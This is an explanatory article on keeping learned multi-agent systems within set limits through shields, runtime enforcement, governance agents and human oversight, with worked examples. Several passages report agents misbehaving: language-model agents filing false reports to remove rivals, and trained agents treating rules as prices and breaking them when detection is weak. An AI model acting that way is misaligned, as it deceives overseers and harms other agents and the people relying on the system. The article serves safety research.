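# Governing learned multi-agent systems with shields, runtime enforcement and human oversight

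## The parts of the architecture and the problem they address

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment, where what happens next depends on all their actions. Each agent is a program that observes part of the environment and uses a rule, called its policy, to choose its next action from what it has observed. Most current policies are learned from data or rewards rather than written by hand. Developers have built such systems for traffic management and robot control and, more recently, for marketing on social media. Governing a multi-agent system means keeping the agents' combined behaviour within limits set in advance for physical safety, by law or by an organisation's rules. The written statement of those limits is called the specification, and it may be a formula that a program can check or a paragraph of plain instructions.

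Checking the agents one at a time is not enough, because their joint action, the combination of actions that all agents take at one step, can break a rule that each agent appears to follow. Suppose a company gives two purchasing agents a common budget of €10,000 and the rule that no order may exceed the remaining balance. Both agents read the balance at nine o'clock, see €10,000, and order goods for €6,000 each. Each order is within the balance its agent saw, but together they overspend by €2,000. Training either agent to follow the rule more strictly would not prevent this, since each already does.

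The same problem can make robots collide. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents on neighbouring squares of a corridor. Staying put is harmless, and so is moving left into a free square, but the agents collide if one stays put while the agent on its right moves left. Language-model agents can also develop group behaviour that isn't visible in any single agent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reviews experiments in which populations of these agents settled on strongly biased conventions, although the individual agents had no built-in preference.

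### Markov games and two kinds of policy

The usual mathematical description of several learning agents is the Markov game. It consists of

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*;
- a set of states *S*, each a full description of the situation;
- for each agent *i*, a set of actions *Aⁱ*, from which a joint action *a* = (*a¹*, …, *aⁿ*) takes one per agent;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the chance that joint action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
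- for each agent, a reward *Rⁱ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a number it collects at each step.

Each agent tries to learn a policy that maximises the expected value of Σ *γᵗRⁱ*, the sum of its discounted rewards over all steps *t*. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. In the budget example, the state is the balance, the joint action is (€6,000, €6,000), and the next state is an overdraft. Nothing in this definition marks an action as forbidden, so a designer who wants to forbid something has to encode it as a number in the reward or restrict the agents' actions in some other way.

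The kind of policy determines how firm that restriction can be. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error in the environment where it will work, or in a simulation of it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' grid agents have five possible moves and a finite map, and a designer can write a rough model of where each joint move leads. A program can then check every combination beforehand, so a proof of safety can hold whatever the policy proposes, even early in training when it proposes poor moves.

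A language-model agent is built on a model already trained on text, and a developer steers it with a prompt that states its goal and rules. Software around the model turns some of its text into actions, such as a search or a payment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, write the agent's policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. This resembles the grid agent's policy, but the possible actions now include any text, nobody has a list of the states, and a rule such as "do not post toxic content" has no exact boundary. *Contemporary Agent Technology* contrasts this with older multi-agent systems, whose designers wrote norms in logic, and doubts that anyone can know what a norm's concepts mean inside a language model. Exact guarantees for such agents therefore extend roughly as far as software can parse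 their actions. A program can verify the amount and payee of a payment, but deciding whether the email sent with it misleads the supplier requires judgement.

### Why a penalty in the reward does not suffice

Penalising violations more heavily, the obvious remedy, did not guarantee collision-free behaviour at any penalty level when ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried it with independent Q-learning. In this method, each agent learns alone and ignores the others. Two agents had to reach their targets on four small maps without colliding. An agent earned 100 points for reaching its target, lost 1 for each move and, in the basic set-up, lost 30 for colliding with the other agent. When the collision penalty was raised, the agents took more steps to arrive, and on two of the maps they learned to give up on reaching the target.

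That last result is what one would predict from the expected reward. If a useful move has a small probability *q* of causing a collision, and a collision carries a penalty *c*, the expected penalty for the move is *qc*. If *c* is large enough, this exceeds anything the agent could gain by moving. The penalty discourages harmless moves as well as harmful ones, and the agent can still choose the harmful ones.

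A better learning algorithm helped on three of the four maps. Independent Q-learning averaged between 11.6 and 72.6 collisions on those maps in evaluation, while CQ-learning, in which agents take account of each other only where conflicts arise, averaged between 0.2 and 0.4. On the fourth map, independent Q-learning caused no collisions and CQ-learning averaged 0.9. Some of CQ-learning's collisions may have come from exploration rather than the learned policy, because agents still explored at a rate of 5% during evaluation. Under the same conditions, however, CQ-learning with a shield, which replaced unsafe joint moves before they took effect, had no collisions on any map. No choice of penalty can prevent all collisions during training, because an agent that learns only from rewards has to collide to learn that collisions are penalised.

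*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds an argument about detection. Training can only penalise violations that someone or something detects. If an agent gains *b* from a violation and receives a penalty *c* with probability *p*, it still benefits on average whenever *b* is larger than *pc*. In the paper's terms, norms under such training remain prices. The problem is worse with several agents, because agents then do much of the monitoring, often inside the same pipeline, and overall compliance falls to the level of the weakest detection channel. The paper concludes that constraints nobody may break belong at interfaces, protocols and resource boundaries, where someone can verify them without relying on the policies on either side. For the two purchasing agents, that means the account they both pay from.

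Penalties are still useful. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield penalizes each agent whose action it changes so that the agent can learn to propose a better one, but safety no longer depends on how well the agent learns.

### The three parts

In a December 2025 paper on reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy), *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, Stella Dong proposed combining three safeguards around learned policies: shielding or runtime enforcement of safety constraints, governance agents that keep checking calibration and consistency, and human authority over high-stakes decisions. She proposed this as future work and did not test it on learned policies. The agents in her experiment were language models with fixed roles specified in their prompts.

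**The enforcement layer** is software outside the policies that inspects each proposed action before it takes effect. It checks the action or joint action against the specification, using the current state or whatever context is available. It then lets the original action through, replaces it, or allows no action for the moment. A shield is an enforcement layer that a program computes in advance from a model of the environment and the specification, so that some safe action always remains available. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also require their central shield to change as few agents' actions as possible. Given the two €6,000 orders, it would let one through and stop the other. An enforcement layer can err by letting a violating action through (a miss) or by stopping a compliant one (a false block).

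**Governance agents** review the other agents' outputs, including any stated confidence, and do no task work themselves. They respond with objections, requests for revision or a referral to a person. One of their jobs is to test calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Another is to check consistency, which is whether several outputs can all be true or all be carried out together. Dong's governance agent compares results across roles and flags contradictions and invented content. If one purchasing agent reports a supplier's price as €40 a unit and another books the same item at €55, both orders may fit the budget, and only comparing them reveals the discrepancy.

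**Human authority** covers high-stakes decisions, where the possible harm is large, hard to reverse or legally significant for a person. Before a proposed action takes effect, escalation sends it to a human with some account of the reasons for it. The human approves it, refuses it or returns a changed instruction. Until the human answers, the system needs a fallback action, such as holding the order. In Dong's design, a separate software agent decides when a case needs a person and writes the summary the person reads, so the quality of human control depends partly on that agent.

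Malomgré and Simoens (2026) describe a similar division of labour in *The Alignment Flywheel*. In their running example, a hospital assistant drafts a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine. A separate evaluator returns a safety score for the draft and its uncertainty about that score. The governance side adds a second uncertainty, which measures how poorly past audits have covered this kind of case. If both uncertainties are below their thresholds, the enforcement layer allows the reply when the score is safe and blocks it when the score is unsafe. Here the audits have barely covered such questions, so the draft goes to a verification queue whatever its score. Malomgré and Simoens have shown that the arrangement runs in two demonstration scenarios, but they say they lack empirical evidence for some of its intended uses.

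### Making violations impossible, or punishing them

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, in which explicit norms govern software agents, worked on this division long before language models. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with the central distinction. Regimentation makes agents unable to violate a constraint. The alternative leaves them able to violate it but gives them reasons not to, usually by detecting and sanctioning violations. Much of the older literature calls this alternative "enforcement", but an enforcement layer in the sense used above mostly regiments, so "sanctioning" is the safer word.

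Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, formalize the difference between regimentation and sanctioning. They model the system as a tree of states connected by actions, with some states marked as violations. In their simplest case, an agent earns 1 for violating and 0 for complying. Regimentation removes the branch that leads to the violation. Perfect sanctioning keeps both branches but reverses the payoffs, which makes violation irrational but still possible.

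Shields regiment behaviour, meaning that they prevent violations. The "guard" in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) links the two literatures. It is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states the system may enter. A good guard prevents every violation, leaves compliant behaviour alone, and always permits at least one next step. Preventing violations can mean intervening early. In one of the paper's examples, the forbidden state lies three steps ahead on a path with no exits, so the guard has to block the first step even though that step breaks no rule.

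Regimentation works only where the action passes through something the designer controls. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, which can build an account that nobody can overdraw but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, an enforcement layer cannot stop a purchasing agent from promising a supplier €6,000 by email if the agent's emails bypass it. Noriega and colleagues also mention systems that assign a governor to each agent. Two such governors, each checking one order against an old balance, would pass both orders, so they would need a shared and current record of spending.

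There is also a case for leaving violations possible. Grossi and colleagues point out that whoever writes a norm cannot foresee every circumstance, and an agent that can break the norm can respond to the case in front of it. They also describe a compromise in which the system lets the action happen, checks the result, and undoes it if it is unacceptable, as a database does when two updates conflict. This suits a draft or a reservation, but it doesn't help with a payment that has already left the bank.

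Governance agents mostly belong on the sanctioning side, because they look for violations and errors and trigger a response. If a governance agent's objection automatically stops an action, the agent has become part of the enforcement layer, with its own misses and false blocks. Grossi and colleagues ask who controls the enforcers. An agent that is supposed to punish violations can fail to do so, so it needs norms of its own, and those need enforcing in turn. This regress stops only at a level where the norms are regimented or the sanctions follow automatically.

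Ye and Steinhardt's experiments show what can happen when agents police one another and nobody verifies their reports. They placed language-model agents in three simulated competitions, where any agent could report another for breaking the rules and a single report removed its target. Half the agents had a good disposition and half had a bad one. Some of the bad agents had learned only from bad advice and insecure code, not from reports or competition, but they still filed false reports against rivals. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the simulated fishery, the same models reported mostly real offenders, probably because a rival's overfishing left fewer fish for them.

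A governance agent does no task work and has no rival to remove, so these numbers should not apply to it directly. It still seems likely that a defect from unrelated training can affect how such an agent reports on others. To address this problem, Ye and Steinhardt scored each agent's reliability over time, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism wrongly removed good agents half as often as the naive version did at the same rate of removing bad ones.

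## How a shield is computed for one learned policy

Shields give the strongest guarantees of any enforcement layer, and the method is easiest to follow for a single agent. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware that is too complex to verify as a whole. In their example, a controller sets the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may adapt to sensors, the time of day and the weather, so a complete proof of its behaviour may be infeasible. An engineer can still list the few properties that matter most, such as never giving both roads a green light. From that list, a program builds a small component that monitors the controller's output and corrects it where necessary, so only this component needs a proof.

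*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to learned policies, which raise the same difficulty. The shield needs a specification, a rough model of the environment and the agent's proposed actions, but no information about how the policy chooses those actions.

### From specification to permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn to keep energy use low, because nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Building the shield takes six steps.

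1. A designer writes the specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. *G* means "at every step" and *X* means "at the next step". For the tank, *G*(level > 0) and *G*(level < 100) forbid running dry and overflowing. The formula *G*((open ∧ *X* close) → (*XX* close ∧ *XXX* close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, which limits wear. A fourth formula requires the same after opening.
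2. A program translates the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the events of each step and enters an error state when a violation occurs. This works because all four formulas are safety properties, so every violation shows at a definite moment. The automaton also supplies memory, since its state records how recently the valve moved.
3. The designer describes the environment in another automaton, the abstraction. It lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. Up to 1 litre leaves the tank each second, and between 1 and 2 litres enter while the valve is open. Energy use does not appear, because it has no bearing on safety.
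4. The program forms the product of the two automata, whose states pair a state of the specification with a state of the environment. The tank's product has 602 states.
5. The program treats the product as a safety game. At each step, one player, standing for the environment, picks any observation that the abstraction allows. The other player, standing for the system, answers with an action and wins if the game never reaches an error state.
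6. The program repeatedly removes states in which the system player has no safe answer.

The last step is the core of the method. Let *F* be the set of product states without a violation, and let *next*(*g*, *l*, *a*) be the state that follows *g* after observation *l* and action *a*. The program starts with *W*₀ = *F* and computes

*W*ₖ₊₁ = { *g* ∈ *W*ₖ : for every observation *l* there is an action *a* with *next*(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*ₖ }.

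Removing one state can leave another without a safe action, so the program repeats the pass until nothing changes. The set that remains, *W*, is the winning region: from any state in it, the system player can keep the specification whatever the environment does. The permitted actions after observation *l* in state *g* are

{ *a* : *next*(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W* }.

Inside the winning region, the shield always has at least one action to permit. At run time it only looks up the actions permitted in the current state, because all the planning happened beforehand. The tank's shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water and would bring a tank at 94 litres to the forbidden 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the passes, without the designer having to specify it.

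### A car approaching a wall

A smaller example lets us work through the passes by hand. A car is at distance *d* from a wall and has speed *v*, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if *d* would fall below 0. The wall does not move, so the environment player has no choices.

The first pass removes the states (*d*, *v*) in which every action causes an immediate crash. At (0,2) the car can slow only to 1, and it has no room left. At (0,3) and (1,3) it can slow only to 2, which is also too fast. The first pass keeps (2,3), because slowing to 2 takes the car to (0,2) without a crash. The second pass removes (2,3), because (0,2) is no longer in the set and staying at speed 3 would cause an immediate crash. The third pass removes nothing. The remaining states are those with *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2, where the right-hand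 side is the distance the car covers under full braking.

The shield then permits exactly the actions that lead to a remaining state:

| State (*d*, *v*) | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | to (1,0): permitted | to (0,1): permitted | crash: blocked |
| (3,2) | to (2,1): permitted | to (1,2): permitted | to (0,3): blocked |
| (3,3) | to (1,2): permitted | to (0,3): blocked | not available |
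| (5,3) | to (3,2): permitted | to (2,3): blocked | not available |
| (6,3) | to (4,2): permitted | to (3,3): permitted | not available |

At (3,2), speeding up takes the car to (0,3), which is at the wall but not past it. A check of only the next state would allow the move, but a crash would then be unavoidable, because even full braking carries the car forward by 2 on the following step. The guard of Alechina and colleagues had to block an apparently harmless first step for the same reason.

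### Masking actions or replacing them

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-choice shield, which they call preemptive, gives the agent a list of only the safe actions. At (3,2), the car's policy would choose between slowing down and keeping its speed. A post-choice shield, which they call post-posed, checks the action the agent proposes and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

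Masking gives the agent what looks like an ordinary environment in which the unsafe actions do not exist. A learning algorithm that converges in such environments therefore still converges under masking, provided the agent can also observe the shield's state where that matters. Unlike masking, replacement works with a finished policy that cannot take a list of allowed actions as input. It also preserves convergence, but only if the rule for choosing the replacement action stays the same over time.

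When a shield replaces an action during training, the designer must also decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the proposed action, much as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do, though a penalty does not guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions. They also consider giving the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and they may even be part of its best policy. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

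In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielding during training also sped up learning. With a shield, a simulated car learned more quickly to drive around a block and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation but made no difference to the score. On one grid map, the agent found the best route only when it could submit three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected. Computing the shields took about two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank.

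A designer can instead add the shield only at deployment. This takes less work if the policy is trained in a simulator where crashes do no harm. But the policy has learned to rely on actions that the shield will now replace, and it may do badly in the states that the replacements lead to. The size of this loss in practice is unclear from these experiments, because they only compare training with and without a shield.

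### Blocking no more than necessary

A shield that always made a car brake would be safe but useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimal interference as well as correctness. The shield may change the original output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. For learning agents, Alshiekh and colleagues interpret this to mean that the shield blocks an action only if no later choices could guarantee avoiding a violation.

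*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) correspondingly defines the best shield as the most permissive one, which allows the largest set of actions in every state. This shield is unique, and it permits exactly the actions that at least one correct shield permits. For the car, it is the shield in the table, and the always-brake shield permits only some of the same actions. Uniqueness holds for one agent in a known model. When each agent has its own shield, the shields also need some way to coordinate.

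A shield is "minimal" only relative to the abstraction. If the designer had assumed the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would have to block opening the valve at lower levels, even if the real inflow never exceeded 2. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that, for each blocked action, some environment consistent with the abstraction makes the action dangerous, and that environment may not be the real one.

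The choice of replacement matters too. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the traffic controller proposes green for both roads. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but the better choice depends on the controller's next outputs, which the shield can't predict. Bloem and colleagues let the shield track both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. They also require it to return to the controller's own outputs within *k* steps. If another violation occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode that guarantees correctness but no longer tries to keep deviations small.

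### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield treats every possible outcome alike, however unlikely. Suppose each attempt to slow the car fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the speed unchanged. In the safety game, the environment player can make the brakes fail every time, so no moving car is safe. The winning region shrinks to the states with *v* = 0, and the shield never lets the car start moving.

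Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the yes-or-no question with a comparison of risks. For each action *a* in state *s*, a program computes *val*ₛ(*a*), the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes *a* and then acts as safely as possible. The lowest of these values is *optval*ₛ. The shield permits

{ *a* : *δ* · *val*ₛ(*a*) ≤ *optval*ₛ },

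where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *δ* = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with *δ* = 0 it blocks nothing.

With *δ* = 0.1, the shield for the car with unreliable brakes permits actions up to ten times as risky as the safest one. At (3,2), the crash risk is about 0.02% for slowing down and about 2% for keeping speed, so the shield blocks keeping speed. At (1,2), slowing down has a crash risk of about 2%, but the shield permits it because every alternative makes a crash certain. A fixed limit of 1% would leave the car with no permitted action there. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit partly to avoid this problem.

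One test of the shield used the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where being caught by a ghost counts as the violation. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned by observing them on small maps. On a small map with one ghost, the shield took about ten minutes to compute and raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On the largest map, with four ghosts, it took about five and a half hours to compute. It raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

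The short horizon is deliberate. Jansen and colleagues point out that the probability of an eventual violation is often one in the long run, and that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. But a limit on short-term risk says little about a long run. If each step independently carries a risk of 0.001, the risk over 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a risk of about 0.00001 per step.

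*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness formally for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are Markov games with one agent. It shows that a *δ*-shield gives no guarantee on the overall probability of a violation, because several actions that are each acceptable can together exceed the limit. It also proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep the probability of a violation within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

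A shield that observes only the path an agent takes cannot always enforce a risk limit without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose an agent is sent at random to room A or room B, with equal probability. Each room has a harmless move and a fatal one, and the specification allows a 50% risk overall. A policy that makes the fatal move in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that makes it in both is certain to fail. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it observes only the room the agent enters. Permitting both fatal moves is therefore unsafe, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

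A safe shield can still be permissive enough that allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues work towards such a shield step by step, starting from the classical shield and going through a log of past decisions. For each logged choice, a program computes the highest risk of any policy the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice. The program adds the choice only if this risk stays within the limit. Such a shield has to keep track of what the agent did earlier, because an action that is acceptable after a cautious start may be unacceptable after a risky one.

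The shields were compared on several small simulated tasks. In one, a drone must deliver packages while avoiding other drones, but the agent maximises reward without regard to safety. The results below are for a limit of 20% on the chance of reaching a bad state.

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of actions allowed | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | – |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 2,700 |
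| *δ*-shield comparing risks by difference | 24.0% | 100% | 2,600 |
| Built in advance from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 1,600 |
| Extended after each episode | 16.0% | 53.8% | 700 |

The *δ*-shield blocked nothing here and broke the limit. The version that compares risks by ratio rejected any action with a positive risk, just as the classical shield does, because each task has a policy that avoids every risk and *optval* is therefore 0 at the start. The shields built from past decisions kept to the limit, allowed two to three times as many actions as the classical one, and used less than 500 MB of memory. Heck and colleagues measured the share of permitted actions rather than reward, so the results don't show how much faster the drone would deliver. They also assumed that the model was exactly right.

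### Computing the shield while the agent acts

Computing a shield in advance means analysing every state, including the many that the agent will never reach. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables describing them. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2020) avoids most of this work by computing only what the next decision needs. The method suits agents that do not decide at every step. For example, a robot that has entered a corridor does not have to choose its next turn until it reaches the far end, so a program can compute the shield for that choice while the robot travels.

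While the agent completes its current task, the program builds a small model of everything that could happen until the next decision and for *h* steps after it. For each task *t* available there, it computes *val*(*t*), the lowest achievable probability of a violation within that horizon. This takes into account that other agents will have moved in the meantime. The shield then permits the tasks with

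*δ* · *val*(*t*) ≤ min *val*(*t′*),

where the minimum is over all available tasks *t′*. If another agent makes an observable choice before the decision is due, the program can repeat the calculation with one uncertainty fewer.

The test case was the game *Snake* with two players. For horizons of up to 17 steps, the program always finished in under a second. At 20 steps, it took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially from there. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues, who computed their shield in advance, needed about six hours for a ten-step horizon on a map of similar size. Online computation therefore needs a fallback action for when the answer comes too late, at least where the agent cannot wait.

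With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games after training, compared with 54% without a shield. The gap probably overstates how much a shield helps a capable agent, because the learning agent's only input was the distance to the next apple. Without the shield, it had no information about where the other snake was.

### Continuous motion

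The methods so far need finitely many states, or a finite abstraction of them. For vehicles and robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function *h*(*x*) of the state *x* that is at least 0 in the region where the system should stay and negative outside it. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* under the control input *u*, the filter accepts only inputs that satisfy

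∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*κh*(*x*),

with a constant *κ* > 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. While *h* is large, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to 0, the more slowly it may fall, and at 0 it may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside the region stays there. If the policy proposes an input that breaks the condition, the filter applies the nearest input that satisfies it. In mathematical terms, it minimises ‖*u* − *u*_learned‖² under the condition.

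For a car that can brake at up to *b* metres per second squared, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance left over after full braking. The condition then limits the acceleration to at most *b*(*κh*/*v* − 1). With *b* = 5 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If *κ* = 1 per second, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate at 20 metres from the wall. At 15 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 10 metres at full strength. The simpler choice *h* = *d* would fail in much the same way as a one-step check, because the rate of change of distance depends on the current speed, which no braking command can change instantly.

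Finding *h* is the difficult part. For every state in the region, *h* must leave at least one acceptable input that the motors and brakes can deliver. The braking-distance formula provides *h* for a car on a straight road, but there may be no such formula for a robot arm among moving people.

A backup controller sidesteps the search for a formula. The designer supplies a simple controller *β*, such as "brake until stationary", and determines the set *R* of recoverable states, from which *β* keeps the system safe. At each step, a program simulates the learned policy's action *π*(*x*) and applies

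- *π*(*x*), if the resulting state lies in *R*;
- *β*(*x*), otherwise.

The system then never leaves *R*, because every accepted action leads into *R* and the backup controller keeps it there. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version of this method, model predictive shielding, and note that it only switches between two policies, whereas their own shield evaluates all available options. A backup controller that brakes gently has fewer recoverable states, so it takes over earlier than the most permissive shield would. Brorholt and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that the simulated step is conclusive only if the environment is deterministic. If another vehicle might pull out, the program has to check every outcome.

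### When the environment model is wrong or learned

All these guarantees hold only for a model of the environment, called the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to be conservative, meaning that it must allow everything the real environment can do. It may allow more, but the shield may then block actions unnecessarily. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the guarantee no longer holds. The safety game counts such an event as a win for the system player, since the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. In the tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge these cases into a single "paradise state" from which every continuation counts as winning. A shield built this way therefore stops blocking anything once it has observed a deviation from the abstraction, which is when an operator would want more caution. A practical system should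 treat that state as an alarm and switch to a fallback action.

In the car example, even one braking failure that the abstraction leaves out can cause a crash. The shield permits speed 3 at distance 3 because full braking then stops the car just in time. If the first attempt to brake fails, the car moves to (0,3) and crashes at the next step. A designer who expects at most one failed attempt before the car stops can include it in the abstraction, and the shield then requires a distance of 6 at full speed instead of 3. Each such allowance makes the car slower, and deciding how many are worth making requires knowledge of real brakes.

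Where nobody knows the probabilities, a program can estimate them from experience. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, a program counts what follows each action and calculates an interval for each probability. It then recomputes the shield from time to time. The shield permits the actions *a* in state *s* that satisfy

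*P*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 1 − *θ*,

where *P*(*s*, *a*) is the highest achievable probability of staying safe for the next *h* steps after *a*, and *θ* is the tolerated risk. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those within a margin *κ* of the safest.

Because the probabilities are intervals, *P*(*s*, *a*) is also an interval, and the designer has to decide which end to compare with the limit. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic shield uses 10% and permits it. The robust shield protects against estimation errors, but early in training, when the intervals are wide, it may block so many actions that the agent never collects the data needed to narrow the intervals. The optimistic shield lets the agent collect that data, but it also permits actions whose true risk may exceed the limit.

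One of the estimators computes its intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. For a single probability at 95% confidence, 100 observations give a margin of about ±0.14, and 10,000 give about ±0.014. A margin of ±0.001 takes about 1.8 million observations of the same action in the same state. When violations are rare, sharper bounds need far fewer observations. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to put the risk below 0.001 with the same confidence. But a program that estimates thousands of transitions at once needs a stricter confidence level for each, and therefore more data.

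Brorholt and colleagues' 2026 method also assumes that the environment stays the same while the program counts. This is hard to defend with several learning agents, because each agent's environment includes the others, whose policies change as they learn.

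## Shields for several agents acting together

A classical shield can still work when other agents keep learning, because it can treat them as part of the environment and permit only actions that are safe whatever they do. When agents share a narrow space, this rule permits very few actions. For example, a robot at the end of a corridor may have no action that is safe against every move of its neighbour. A designer can instead treat all the agents as a single player that chooses joint actions. This rules out no safe behaviour, but the computation soon becomes too large as the number of agents grows.

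If each agent can be in *m* positions and has *k* actions, *n* agents have up to *mⁿ* joint states and *kⁿ* joint actions. On a map with 30 free squares and five moves, two agents have 900 joint states and 25 joint actions in each. Four agents have 810,000 joint states and 625 joint actions in each, and ten agents have about 6 × 10¹⁴ joint states and almost ten million joint actions in each. The program that computes the winning region has to work through these combinations, usually more than once.

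Several methods reduce this burden, but depending on the method, the agents have to communicate more, the guarantee becomes weaker, or the shields forbid some safe joint actions.

### Central and factored shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compute a central shield by solving the safety game described in the previous section for joint actions. At run time, the shield receives every agent's position and proposed action and sends back corrections. In the corridor, it replaces "stay, left" with "stay, stay". If the abstraction is correct, no joint action that reaches the environment can violate the specification. But in 2021 the method failed on their grid maps with more than two agents.

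Their factored shields divide the map instead of the agents. In the grid experiments, each shield covers a block of 3 × 3 squares and supervises whichever agents are inside it, up to a fixed number. An agent can cross into the next block only if the shields for both blocks allow it. Otherwise it takes a default safe action, which on a grid is to stay where it is. Because a crossing can be blocked, each shield keeps other agents out of any square whose occupant might have to stay there.

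The amount of computation a factored shield requires depends on the size of its block and the number of agents it can hold, so a larger map needs more shields rather than bigger ones. The results below are averages over ten runs with two agents using CQ-learning.

| Map | Fewest steps possible | Steps without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
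| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The factored shields were slower on every map, and on the MIT map they earned about half the reward of the central shield (38 against 74). Two further tasks, each with four agents, were too large for a central shield. In these tasks, unshielded agents collided about 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes. Agents with factored shields never collided, but in the second task they earned less reward than the unshielded agents. All the shields took less than two minutes to compute.

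Factored shields cause delays at the borders between blocks. When one robot follows another across a border, both could move at once, but the shield for the follower's block has no information about whether the next block's shield will admit the leader, so it makes the follower wait. The method also requires a default action that is always safe, which a car at speed does not have. It saves little computation where many agents crowd together, as Brorholt and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, because a shield for a crowded block is nearly as hard to compute as a central one.

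### Shields that merge and split

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) remove the fixed borders. At each step, a program groups the agents, for example by position, and assigns one shield to each group. Shields merge when their agents approach one another and split when the agents move apart. A merged shield receives all its members' states and proposed actions, so it can let a follower move at the same time as its leader. Agents therefore have to share information only within their group.

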